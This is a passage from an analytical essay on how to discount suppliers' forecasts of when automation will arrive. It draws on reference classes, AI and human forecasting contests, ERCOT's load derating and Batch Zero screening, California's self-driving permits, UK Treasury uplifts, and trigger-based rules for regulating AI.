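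A forecaster can at least avoid choosing cases to suit a conclusion. The National Academies chapter *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* describes a procedure by the forecasting researchers Green and Armstrong. At least five experts list every comparable case they can think of, and only then rate how similar each one is. An administrator turns the ratings into a forecast using a rule fixed beforehand. For the control room, some of the experts should come from utilities and some from suppliers, so that their biases differ.

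#### AI may make old delays irrelevant

Most of the reference class predates AI agents. If software now improves several times faster than it did in 2016, the record of Ford and Volvo could be badly misleading.

A forecaster can combine two reference classes by weighting them. Of the four forecasts by AI developers that have fallen due, two came true on time, though all four looked no more than a year ahead. Giving that 50% record a quarter of the weight and the 20% starting figure the rest produces a new starting figure of about 28%. The weight is a judgment, but writing it down lets a critic argue for a different one. The AI developers' record would deserve more weight if utilities began letting agents act alone, which most telecom operators don't yet do.

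Faster AI progress can affect the milestones differently. AI might be able to do a control room's tasks by 2028 while regulators, insurers and unions take until 2032 to accept it, so a forecaster has the most reason to raise the probability for capability and the least for widespread use.

#### A fixed multiplier is tempting and often wrong

Multiplying the time remaining until every supplier's date by about 2.2, the even-odds ratio in the class, would make accurate forecasts worse. It would have moved Rio Tinto's last date for its trains, which was accurate, from 2018 to 2020. It would also hide the difference between a project that is probably a little late and one that may never be completed.

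Suppliers can also adapt to a multiplier. Cantarelli and colleagues cite studies warning that sponsors may submit lower estimates if they expect an automatic increase. Similarly, a supplier that knows its customers double its delivery times has a reason to quote half the time it expects to take.

Forecasters can also be too cautious. In a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, using reference class forecasts would have stopped some projects that lost money, but it would also have led to the rejection of some worth building. The utility in the example could lose years of savings by treating 2034 as the only safe date.

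Some researchers object to the method itself, arguing that complexity and ordinary error explain many overruns better than bias does, and that past figures can't capture events nobody has imagined. Adjusting an estimate upward also doesn't fix the cause of a delay. That seems right, but a buyer still has to decide how far to trust a supplier's date, and a rough distribution is a better starting point than the date alone.

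### Can forecasting platforms or AI forecasters do better?

A forecaster could instead ask a crowd, a market or an AI system. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect people's probabilities for events, and prediction markets such as Polymarket let people bet on them. Individual forecasters with the best records are known as superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that markets and platforms are well calibrated on short, precisely worded questions, so events they rate at 70% happen about 70% of the time. It is unclear whether they are as well calibrated on distant, vaguely defined events.

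AI forecasters have improved quickly. *AIA Forecaster* (November 2025) reported that an AI system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that draws its questions from data series and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had done so. The institute notes that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

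Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human record comes from individuals working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Its complaint that AI models copy market prices is harder to dismiss, because an earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown in the test. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August reliably beat the price it had been given. A new question about one utility's control room would have no market price to copy.

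In Metaculus's own tournament, professional forecasters scored 20 points per question more than a team of the best AI forecasters in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the lead shrank to 0.26 points in summer 2026, far too small to distinguish from chance. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, found AI systems in five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of those systems, but the leaderboard is public.

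These contests cover subjects such as politics, economics and sport, so they are indirect evidence about deployment dates. Good forecasters have tended to underestimate progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems in 2026, months before it solved one.

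That doesn't mean a platform's estimate for the control room would also be too low. Benchmarks and proofs measure capability, but the control-room forecast is about launch, and companies' launch dates have usually been too early. Forecasters recently surprised by AI's abilities might even overcorrect.

A utility's engineers may know more about control rooms than a superforecaster does, but they won't necessarily predict dates more accurately. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament about long-term risks. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

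AI forecasters seem to benefit from the outside view. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses, reports a survey of people who built AI forecasters for a tournament in autumn 2025. About a third of the prize-winners had their systems look up similar questions that had already resolved, and none of the others did. Among the winners, 40% of the top 15 calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half. The survey had only 39 replies and can't show that these methods caused the winners' success. Prompts labelled "Bayesian" did worse in two small experiments, so telling a system to use Bayes' rule may not make it reason better.

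AI forecasters are weaker at conditional questions, such as how much more likely the control room would be if a regulator approved the system in 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did much worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 still thought AI systems were behind top superforecasters but improving.

A platform or an AI forecaster is probably best used by splitting the supplier's date into shorter-term questions that they answer well, such as whether staff at the trial utility will step in fewer than six times in June 2027. Suppose 70% of projects that will finish on time would pass this check, compared with 30% of late ones. Passing would raise the probability of the on-call version from 60% to 78%, and failing would cut it to 39%. The utility would learn this 18 months before the deadline, while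 it could still keep its operators.

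## How do regulators discount suppliers' forecasts?

Regulators who doubt a supplier's date can scale the forecast down using past cases, make it expensive to submit, demand evidence at each stage, add a standard allowance to the schedule and budget, or restrict what the supplier may call its product. Electricity regulators have gone furthest, because they must decide years ahead how many of the proposed AI data centres will need power.

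### Derating in Texas

A developer planning a data centre gives the local utility a forecast, in which it has an interest, of how many megawatts it will need and from what date. The developer may also ask several utilities to serve the same project, and build wherever power comes first. Utilities in Texas pass these requests to ERCOT, which operates the grid for most of the state. The utilities also gain from high forecasts, because they earn a regulated return on the lines they build.

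ERCOT used to count only requests backed by a signed contract. A 2023 state law required it to accept, when planning new lines, any request that a utility officer vouched for in a letter. *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025) reports that requests resting on officers' letters rose from 92 to 281 between the 2024 and 2025 submissions, and that the data-centre growth expected by 2030 rose from about 30 gigawatts to 78. Some of the increase came from better coverage, since 17 utilities replied in 2025 and only seven in 2024. When ERCOT counted these requests in full in its report on spare capacity, the report implied that generators would fall 6.2% short of demand in the tightest hour of summer 2026.

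ERCOT then looked up how earlier requests had turned out and applied the results to the new ones:

- Data centres due between 2022 and 2024 drew 49.8% of the power they had requested, so ERCOT counts new ones at 49.8%.
- Of the load that officers' letters had promised for 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025, so ERCOT counts such load at 55.4%.
- Large users of all kinds due between 2022 and 2024 started about 220 days late on average. ERCOT assumes a delay of 180 days.

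ERCOT multiplies the first two factors together when a data centre has only a letter. It also uses different discounts for different purposes. To plan transmission lines, it counts contracts in full and drops the delay (ERCOT, *2025 RTP Load Update*, 2025). It uses the harshest version to predict its income, which comes from a fee on electricity used. The table applies each version to a 1,000-megawatt (MW) data centre due on 1 January 2028.

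| Forecast | With a signed contract | With an officer's letter only |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities' own | 1,000 MW from January 2028 | 1,000 MW from January 2028 |
| ERCOT, adjusted | 498 MW from late June 2028 | 276 MW from late June 2028 |
| ERCOT, for planning lines | 1,000 MW from January 2028 | 276 MW from January 2028 |
| ERCOT, for its fee income | 498 MW from the end of 2028 | About 100 MW from the end of 2028 |

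The last figure assumes that the fee forecast multiplies its factors in the same way (1,000 × 0.498 × 0.20). ERCOT had the same evidence for every row. It applied the largest discount where an overestimate would leave its own budget short, and it discounted signed contracts least where an underestimate could leave the grid with too few transmission lines.

The 55.4% factor is probably too low. ERCOT measured it in February 2025, when load promised for December 2024 was only two months overdue and the average delay was seven months. Some of the missing 44.6% was just late, so reducing a request and also delaying it counts the lateness twice. Multiplying by 49.8% may also double-count, because any data centres among the 2024 letters had already lowered the 55.4% figure.

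Early results still favour discounting. The utilities' 2025 submissions implied a peak of 109 GW in 2026, and the forecast built from their 2026 submissions raised that to about 112 GW. Utility Dive reported in the spring that ERCOT itself expected 90.5 to 98 GW. Demand reached a record 91 GW on 22 July, according to Utility Dive. The undiscounted 2026 forecast was therefore 23% too high only a few months ahead, while the record fell just inside ERCOT's range. One summer's peak depends heavily on the weather, and it can't show whether the discounts will be right for 2030.

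Estimates for 2030 are much further apart. The utilities' figure was 208 GW, and ERCOT adjusted it to 138 GW. *Texas Hits New Peak Demand Record, but Supply Constraints will Limit Growth*, by the consultancy Ascend Analytics, estimates 120 GW. Even ERCOT's adjusted figure relies heavily on letters. Texas RE's *NERC and ERCOT Reliability Reports* (2026) shows that 28.2 GW of the 47.8 GW it includes for new large users has no contract.

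A regulator can have good data on past forecasts but lack the legal power to use it to discount new ones. S&P Global reported in June 2025 that ERCOT had to explain to the Texas utility commission why it should not use the higher forecast that the 2023 law called for. The commission agreed to an exception.

### Announced capacity and running capacity

By 2026, the method was no longer adequate for the volume of requests. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gives a preliminary peak of 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, the latter four times the record. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said he expected the actual load to be lower.

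Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that, as of April 2026, large users had requested 445.8 GW through 2033. Nobody had submitted a study to ERCOT for 321 GW of that. Only 5.9 GW was running, and another 3.2 GW had permission to start.

Most of the projects are not due yet, so the running share of 1.3% is not a success rate. The queue's growth is more revealing. It grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Developers can't have found customers, land and equipment for all the added load in eleven months, so the queue must partly reflect how easy it was to submit a request.

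*System Operations Update* (Woodfin, 2026) compares two remedies that ERCOT offered the commission in May 2026. One was to apply a new success rate. To calculate it, ERCOT's staff had used grid measurements and satellite images to check which data centres and similar projects from the 2025 list had started up. The other was to count only projects that passed a new screening process called Batch Zero. ERCOT preferred the screening, and the commission chose it in June.

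### PJM's version, and who pays

PJM runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, including northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres. Its utilities propose increases to the load forecast for large new users, and PJM's staff review them. PJM asks for signed agreements to support the increases in the nearer years and discounts less certain projects in the later years. Its January 2026 forecast was lower for the next few years than the previous one, partly because of stricter vetting, but it still showed the summer peak growing from about 156 GW to 222 GW in ten years.

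Customers pay for errors in this forecast even if nobody builds anything. PJM holds auctions to make sure enough power stations will be available, and the forecast sets how much it buys. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that data centres, both running and forecast, accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the auction covering the year from June 2025. Much of that demand was real, but if developers cancel a tenth of the expected load, households will already have paid to prepare for it.

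### Making a request expensive

Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, is meant to deter speculative requests for grid connections before anyone has to discount them. Developers of sites of 75 MW or more must pay at least $100,000 for a study, show that they control the land, disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere and give evidence of financial commitment.

For a 1,000 MW site, the fee comes to $100 per megawatt, while a data centre's buildings and electrical equipment cost roughly $10 million per megawatt, excluding chips. Speculators and serious developers would both pay the fee readily, so payment is weak evidence that a project is real. Disclosing duplicates should help more, because it lets ERCOT count each project once. Security deposits and contracts help most, for the same reason that a penalty clause helps in the control-room example.

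Batch Zero adds a later and more expensive test. ERCOT used to study requests one at a time, and each new study could invalidate the previous ones. Now it studies all eligible projects together and tells each one how much power it can have in each year from 2028 to 2032. Vegas (2026), in *CEO Update*, describes the "commitment gate" that follows. Developers must sign an agreement and commit money, or ERCOT removes them and recalculates which new lines the remaining projects need. This seems fairer than requiring a large deposit on the first day, because developers know what they will get before they commit money.

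So far the entry requirements have excluded less than ERCOT expected. In its June newsletter, ERCOT (2026) expected roughly 100 GW or more to qualify. By late July about 205 GW was eligible and 274 GW had no qualifying study, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026). Either more projects were serious or the requirements were easier to meet than ERCOT had thought.

ERCOT (2026) told the utility commission in August that it had reviewed 290 of the technical models developers must supply, and that about 18% were acceptable at first. Developers who expected to get power soon should have had better models. ERCOT asks for documents such as a deed or lease to prove site control, but developers only have to sign a declaration for several other requirements, including equipment orders, building contracts and a confirmed customer.

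Governor Greg Abbott ordered a full audit of Texas's data center interconnection queue on 3 August. Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, reports that projects could lose access to the grid if they don't disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community. ERCOT will now ask for purchase orders and contracts where it previously accepted declarations, and will inspect some sites. It plans to report its findings on 10 December 2026.

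The audit has delayed both projects and planning. ERCOT paused 17 projects, with a combined 6.6 GW of planned demand, that needed only its final approval. Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, cites an estimate by the research firm BNEF that the delay could cost developers up to $15 billion. (The 49.8 GW in that title is unrelated to ERCOT's 49.8% factor.) ERCOT missed its August deadline for classifying projects, and its *Delayed Issuance of Batch Zero Conditional Classifications* (2026) announced a second delay on the 31st. It had already skipped its May report on spare capacity and its 2026 transmission plan to wait for better numbers. If ERCOT had kept the crude 49.8% factor, it would have had a forecast to plan with all year.

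Screening also doesn't replace derating. Projects in the most advanced category, about 65 GW in July, will enter the forecast at full size. These signed and studied projects should do better than the 2022–2024 sample, but nobody has shown that they use all the power they request. If they used 49.8% of it, they would need about 32 GW. ERCOT could apply a success rate to the projects that pass and raise it as evidence comes in.

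In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to write national rules for connecting large users, with standard deposits, proof of readiness and penalties for withdrawing. The commission has little authority over the Texas grid. Texas RE's *Large Computational Loads* (2026) lists the work of NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. NERC published a review of gaps in its standards in March 2026 and a guideline in May, but these deal mainly with how large data centres affect the grid once they are running.

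### California's permits and disengagement reports

California asks self-driving companies for evidence in stages. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and opening a service to the public. The Public Utilities Commission has its own series of permits for carrying passengers and charging them. Waymo received its permit to test without a driver in October 2018 and permission to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco, at any hour, in August 2023.

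These permits separate capability from launch, which suppliers' announcements tend to treat as the same thing. During the five years Waymo took, anyone could look up which stage each company had reached. Tesla's Bay Area taxis still have safety drivers, which is a better guide to its prospects in California than the dates Elon Musk has given.

The staged-permit system depends on what companies tell the regulator. On 2 October 2023, one of Cruise's driverless taxis struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it believed that Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. Staged permits let the department act quickly once it knew the facts, but they did not ensure that Cruise would disclose them.

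The state's annual disengagement reports are its best-known evidence and its least useful. Companies testing with a driver had to report how far their cars drove and how often the driver took over or the system stopped driving, which the rules call a disengagement. Journalists ranked companies by miles per disengagement. In 2019 the Chinese company Baidu came first with about 18,000 miles, ahead of Waymo with about 13,000.

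Baidu had driven 108,300 miles with six disengagements, while Waymo had driven 1.45 million miles. If disengagements occur at random, a count of six is consistent with a true average of about 2 to 13 over the miles Baidu drove. Baidu's true average distance between disengagements could therefore have been anywhere from 8,000 to 49,000 miles, a range too wide to rank it above Waymo.

Disengagement figures also had problems that a larger sample would not have fixed. Companies chose where to test, so one could improve its figure by moving from city streets to empty suburbs. They also decided for themselves which takeovers safety required, and a cautious driver who took over early made the software look worse. Tesla reported no autonomous miles for 2018 because its driver-assistance system did not legally count as autonomous. Once a company removes the driver, nobody is left to disengage the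 software, so the measure becomes unavailable when the public starts to need it.

The figures could show a trend within one company on similar roads, but not how safe a car was or when a service would open. In April 2025 the department proposed replacing the reports with data on system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. Since July 2026, a separate state law has allowed police to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

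California's caution has also made residents wait longer for some services. Texas required no such series of permits, and Tesla opened its paid service there first, but Texans also bore more of the risk of early services.

### The UK Treasury's uplifts

Since 2003, Britain's Treasury has told officials to correct their estimates for optimism by adding a percentage that depends on the type of project. For an ordinary building, the starting allowance is 4% on the schedule and 24% on the cost. For projects that develop new equipment, the category closest to automation, it is 54% and 200%. Officials can reduce the allowance as they show they have dealt with risks such as an unclear design or a poor contract.

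The evidence comes from the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald, which reviewed 50 large public projects from the previous 20 years. That is only about eight for each of the six types, and few involved software that had to learn a job.

Rio Tinto's driverless trains allow a rough check of the Treasury's allowances. The trains were budgeted at $371 million in 2008 and ended up costing $940 million, which a 200% uplift, to $1,113 million, would have covered. They were scheduled to take five years and took ten and a half, while a 54% uplift would have allowed only seven years and eight months. In the class of ten automation forecasts used for the control room, only Agility and Aurora took no more than 1.54 times as long as promised. The Treasury's largest schedule allowance therefore looks too small for new automation, though its cost allowance may be large enough.

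An official can apply an uplift quickly, at little cost, and without knowing the technology. An analyst who adds 54% because the guidance requires it also doesn't have to accuse the supplier of anything. But the same percentage applies to careful and careless bidders, and managers who know the extra money is there may spend it.

### Limits on names

Some regulators restrict the words suppliers use. In July 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of false advertising, because the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" suggested the cars could drive themselves. An administrative judge agreed, and the department adopted the main findings in December 2025. It gave Tesla time to change its marketing to avoid having its licence to sell cars suspended. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, and the department announced in February 2026 that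 it would not suspend the licence.

The decision came 41 months after the accusation and nine years after Tesla began selling the "Full Self-Driving" package. Drivers who bought it in the meantime got no money from the case. The decision did not address Musk's predicted dates, because it concerned what the names implied about existing cars. American securities law has the same gap in its treatment of forecasts.

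Once the relevant parts of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 are in force, it will be a crime to use certain terms to market a vehicle unless the government has first authorised it as self-driving. In 2025 the government consulted on which terms to protect, including "self-driving" and "driverless". The Act also covers other marketing that could mislead people about whether they need to watch the road, so a company can't avoid the law simply by inventing a new term.

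The authorisation requirement is a good defence against definition drift. To be authorised, a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, so a supplier that had promised a "self-driving" car by 2028 could not keep the promise by relabelling a driver-assistance system. But suppliers will still be able to announce dates that turn out to be wrong.

### When officials repeat the date

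Governments also publish suppliers' optimistic forecasts as their own. In the November 2017 budget, the British government said that it wanted fully self-driving cars, without a human operator, on the roads by 2021, the year that Ford and BMW had both named. In February 2019 the transport department said that Britain was on track. In 2022 ministers were aiming for 2025, and they later aimed for 2026. The government now plans to have the full legal system for self-driving cars working in the second half of 2027.

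In November 2017, Singapore similarly announced plans for driverless buses in three new districts from 2022, but they did not arrive that year.

An official target can look like independent confirmation of suppliers' forecasts even when it relies on them. In 2018, a parts maker might have counted Ford, BMW and the British government as three separate sources expecting driverless cars by 2021. But the government had no cars of its own to test, so its date probably relied on what the industry told it. Officials could avoid this confusion by publishing the evidence behind a target and naming the companies that supplied it.

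### Too early or too late

Regulators waste money and attention when they rely on a supplier's date that then slips. Customers may pay for power lines to empty land, or a legislature may write detailed rules for a machine that turns out differently. If regulators dismiss a date that proves accurate, they may have no rules when the machine arrives. Driverless mining trucks passed the number forecast for 2030 about four years early, and AI developers' systems have recently beaten many independent forecasts.

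The right discount depends on whether building too much or too little does more harm. Suppose each megawatt of unused capacity costs customers $1 and each missing megawatt costs them $3. To minimise the expected cost, a planner should build enough to have a 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%, chance of covering demand. If those costs are reversed, the figure falls to 25%. The same demand forecast can therefore justify very different amounts of building, which is a good reason for ERCOT to use several discounts.

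Lawmakers are slow and can't always legislate in small steps. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the first draft had barely considered. If the length of task AI can handle keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, as it has recently, a rule that takes a year to write will apply to systems that can do tasks about ten times as long as when drafting began (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

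### Dates or triggers

A rule can take effect on a date or when something measurable happens, and the European Union uses both approaches. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms take on stricter duties when they reach 45 million users a month in the EU. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Regulators can apply either threshold without forecasting when a company will reach it.

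The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were set to start in August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the duties once the standards were ready instead, and by December 2027 at the latest for most uses.

For a power-grid control room, the rule might require operators on shift until an independent log shows that people have stepped in fewer than five times a month for a year. If the number later rose above ten a month, the operators would return. A supplier that was ready in 2028 could remove them in 2029. If it wasn't ready until 2034, the regulator would have lost only the time spent writing the rule.

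Triggers also have weaknesses. Companies can influence the numbers they report, as the disengagement reports showed, and a threshold such as computing power may stop reflecting capability as developers get more of it from the same amount of computing. Even a good measure can give too little warning. If capability doubles every 3.6 months and an agency needs a year to hire inspectors, it should set the threshold at about a tenth of the level that worries it.

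Fixed dates work better than triggers based on measured progress when the obstacle is coordination. Europe's railways had little reason to buy common train control while nobody had to switch off the old signals, and a trigger would have let them all keep waiting for each other. A firm date for switching off the old system could have helped more than any forecast of when the new one would spread. When the obstacle is whether the software works, a trigger seems clearly better, because a date lets the supplier argue for approval it hasn't earned.

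### What an AI regulator could ask for

A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law doesn't require them to say when they expect to reach a given capability, or to account for earlier forecasts.

A regulator that wanted to plan for early arrival, and to discount late arrival fairly, could ask for:

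- every dated forecast the company gives to investors, customers or governments, with a definition of the promised system and the milestone it refers to
- the share of real tasks that its agents finish without help, by length and type of task, in the form that OpenAI published voluntarily
- how often people step in, how many people are on call, and what happens when many systems need help at once
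- how much the company uses a system itself before selling it
- its contracts for power and computing, with duplicates removed

Internal use deserves special attention because OpenAI's staff adopted agents much faster than its customers did, so public sales figures give a late warning. Regulators can also check a company's forecast against its power contracts. A company that forecasts a tenfold increase in use but has contracted for only twice the electricity is counting on very large efficiency gains and should be able to explain them.

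Auditors would need the raw logs and the original definitions. A regulator could then work out each company's record from its own past forecasts, as ERCOT did, although a few dozen forecasts would give only a rough discount factor.

Disclosure could make companies say less. A developer that knows officials will score its forecasts may stop giving dates, and the regulator would then lose warnings that are useful even when inaccurate. Companies also have fair reasons to hide plans from rivals. Texas addresses a similar concern by keeping a confidential version of one of its audit reports. An AI regulator could accept forecasts in confidence and publish them, with the outcomes, once the forecast dates have passed.
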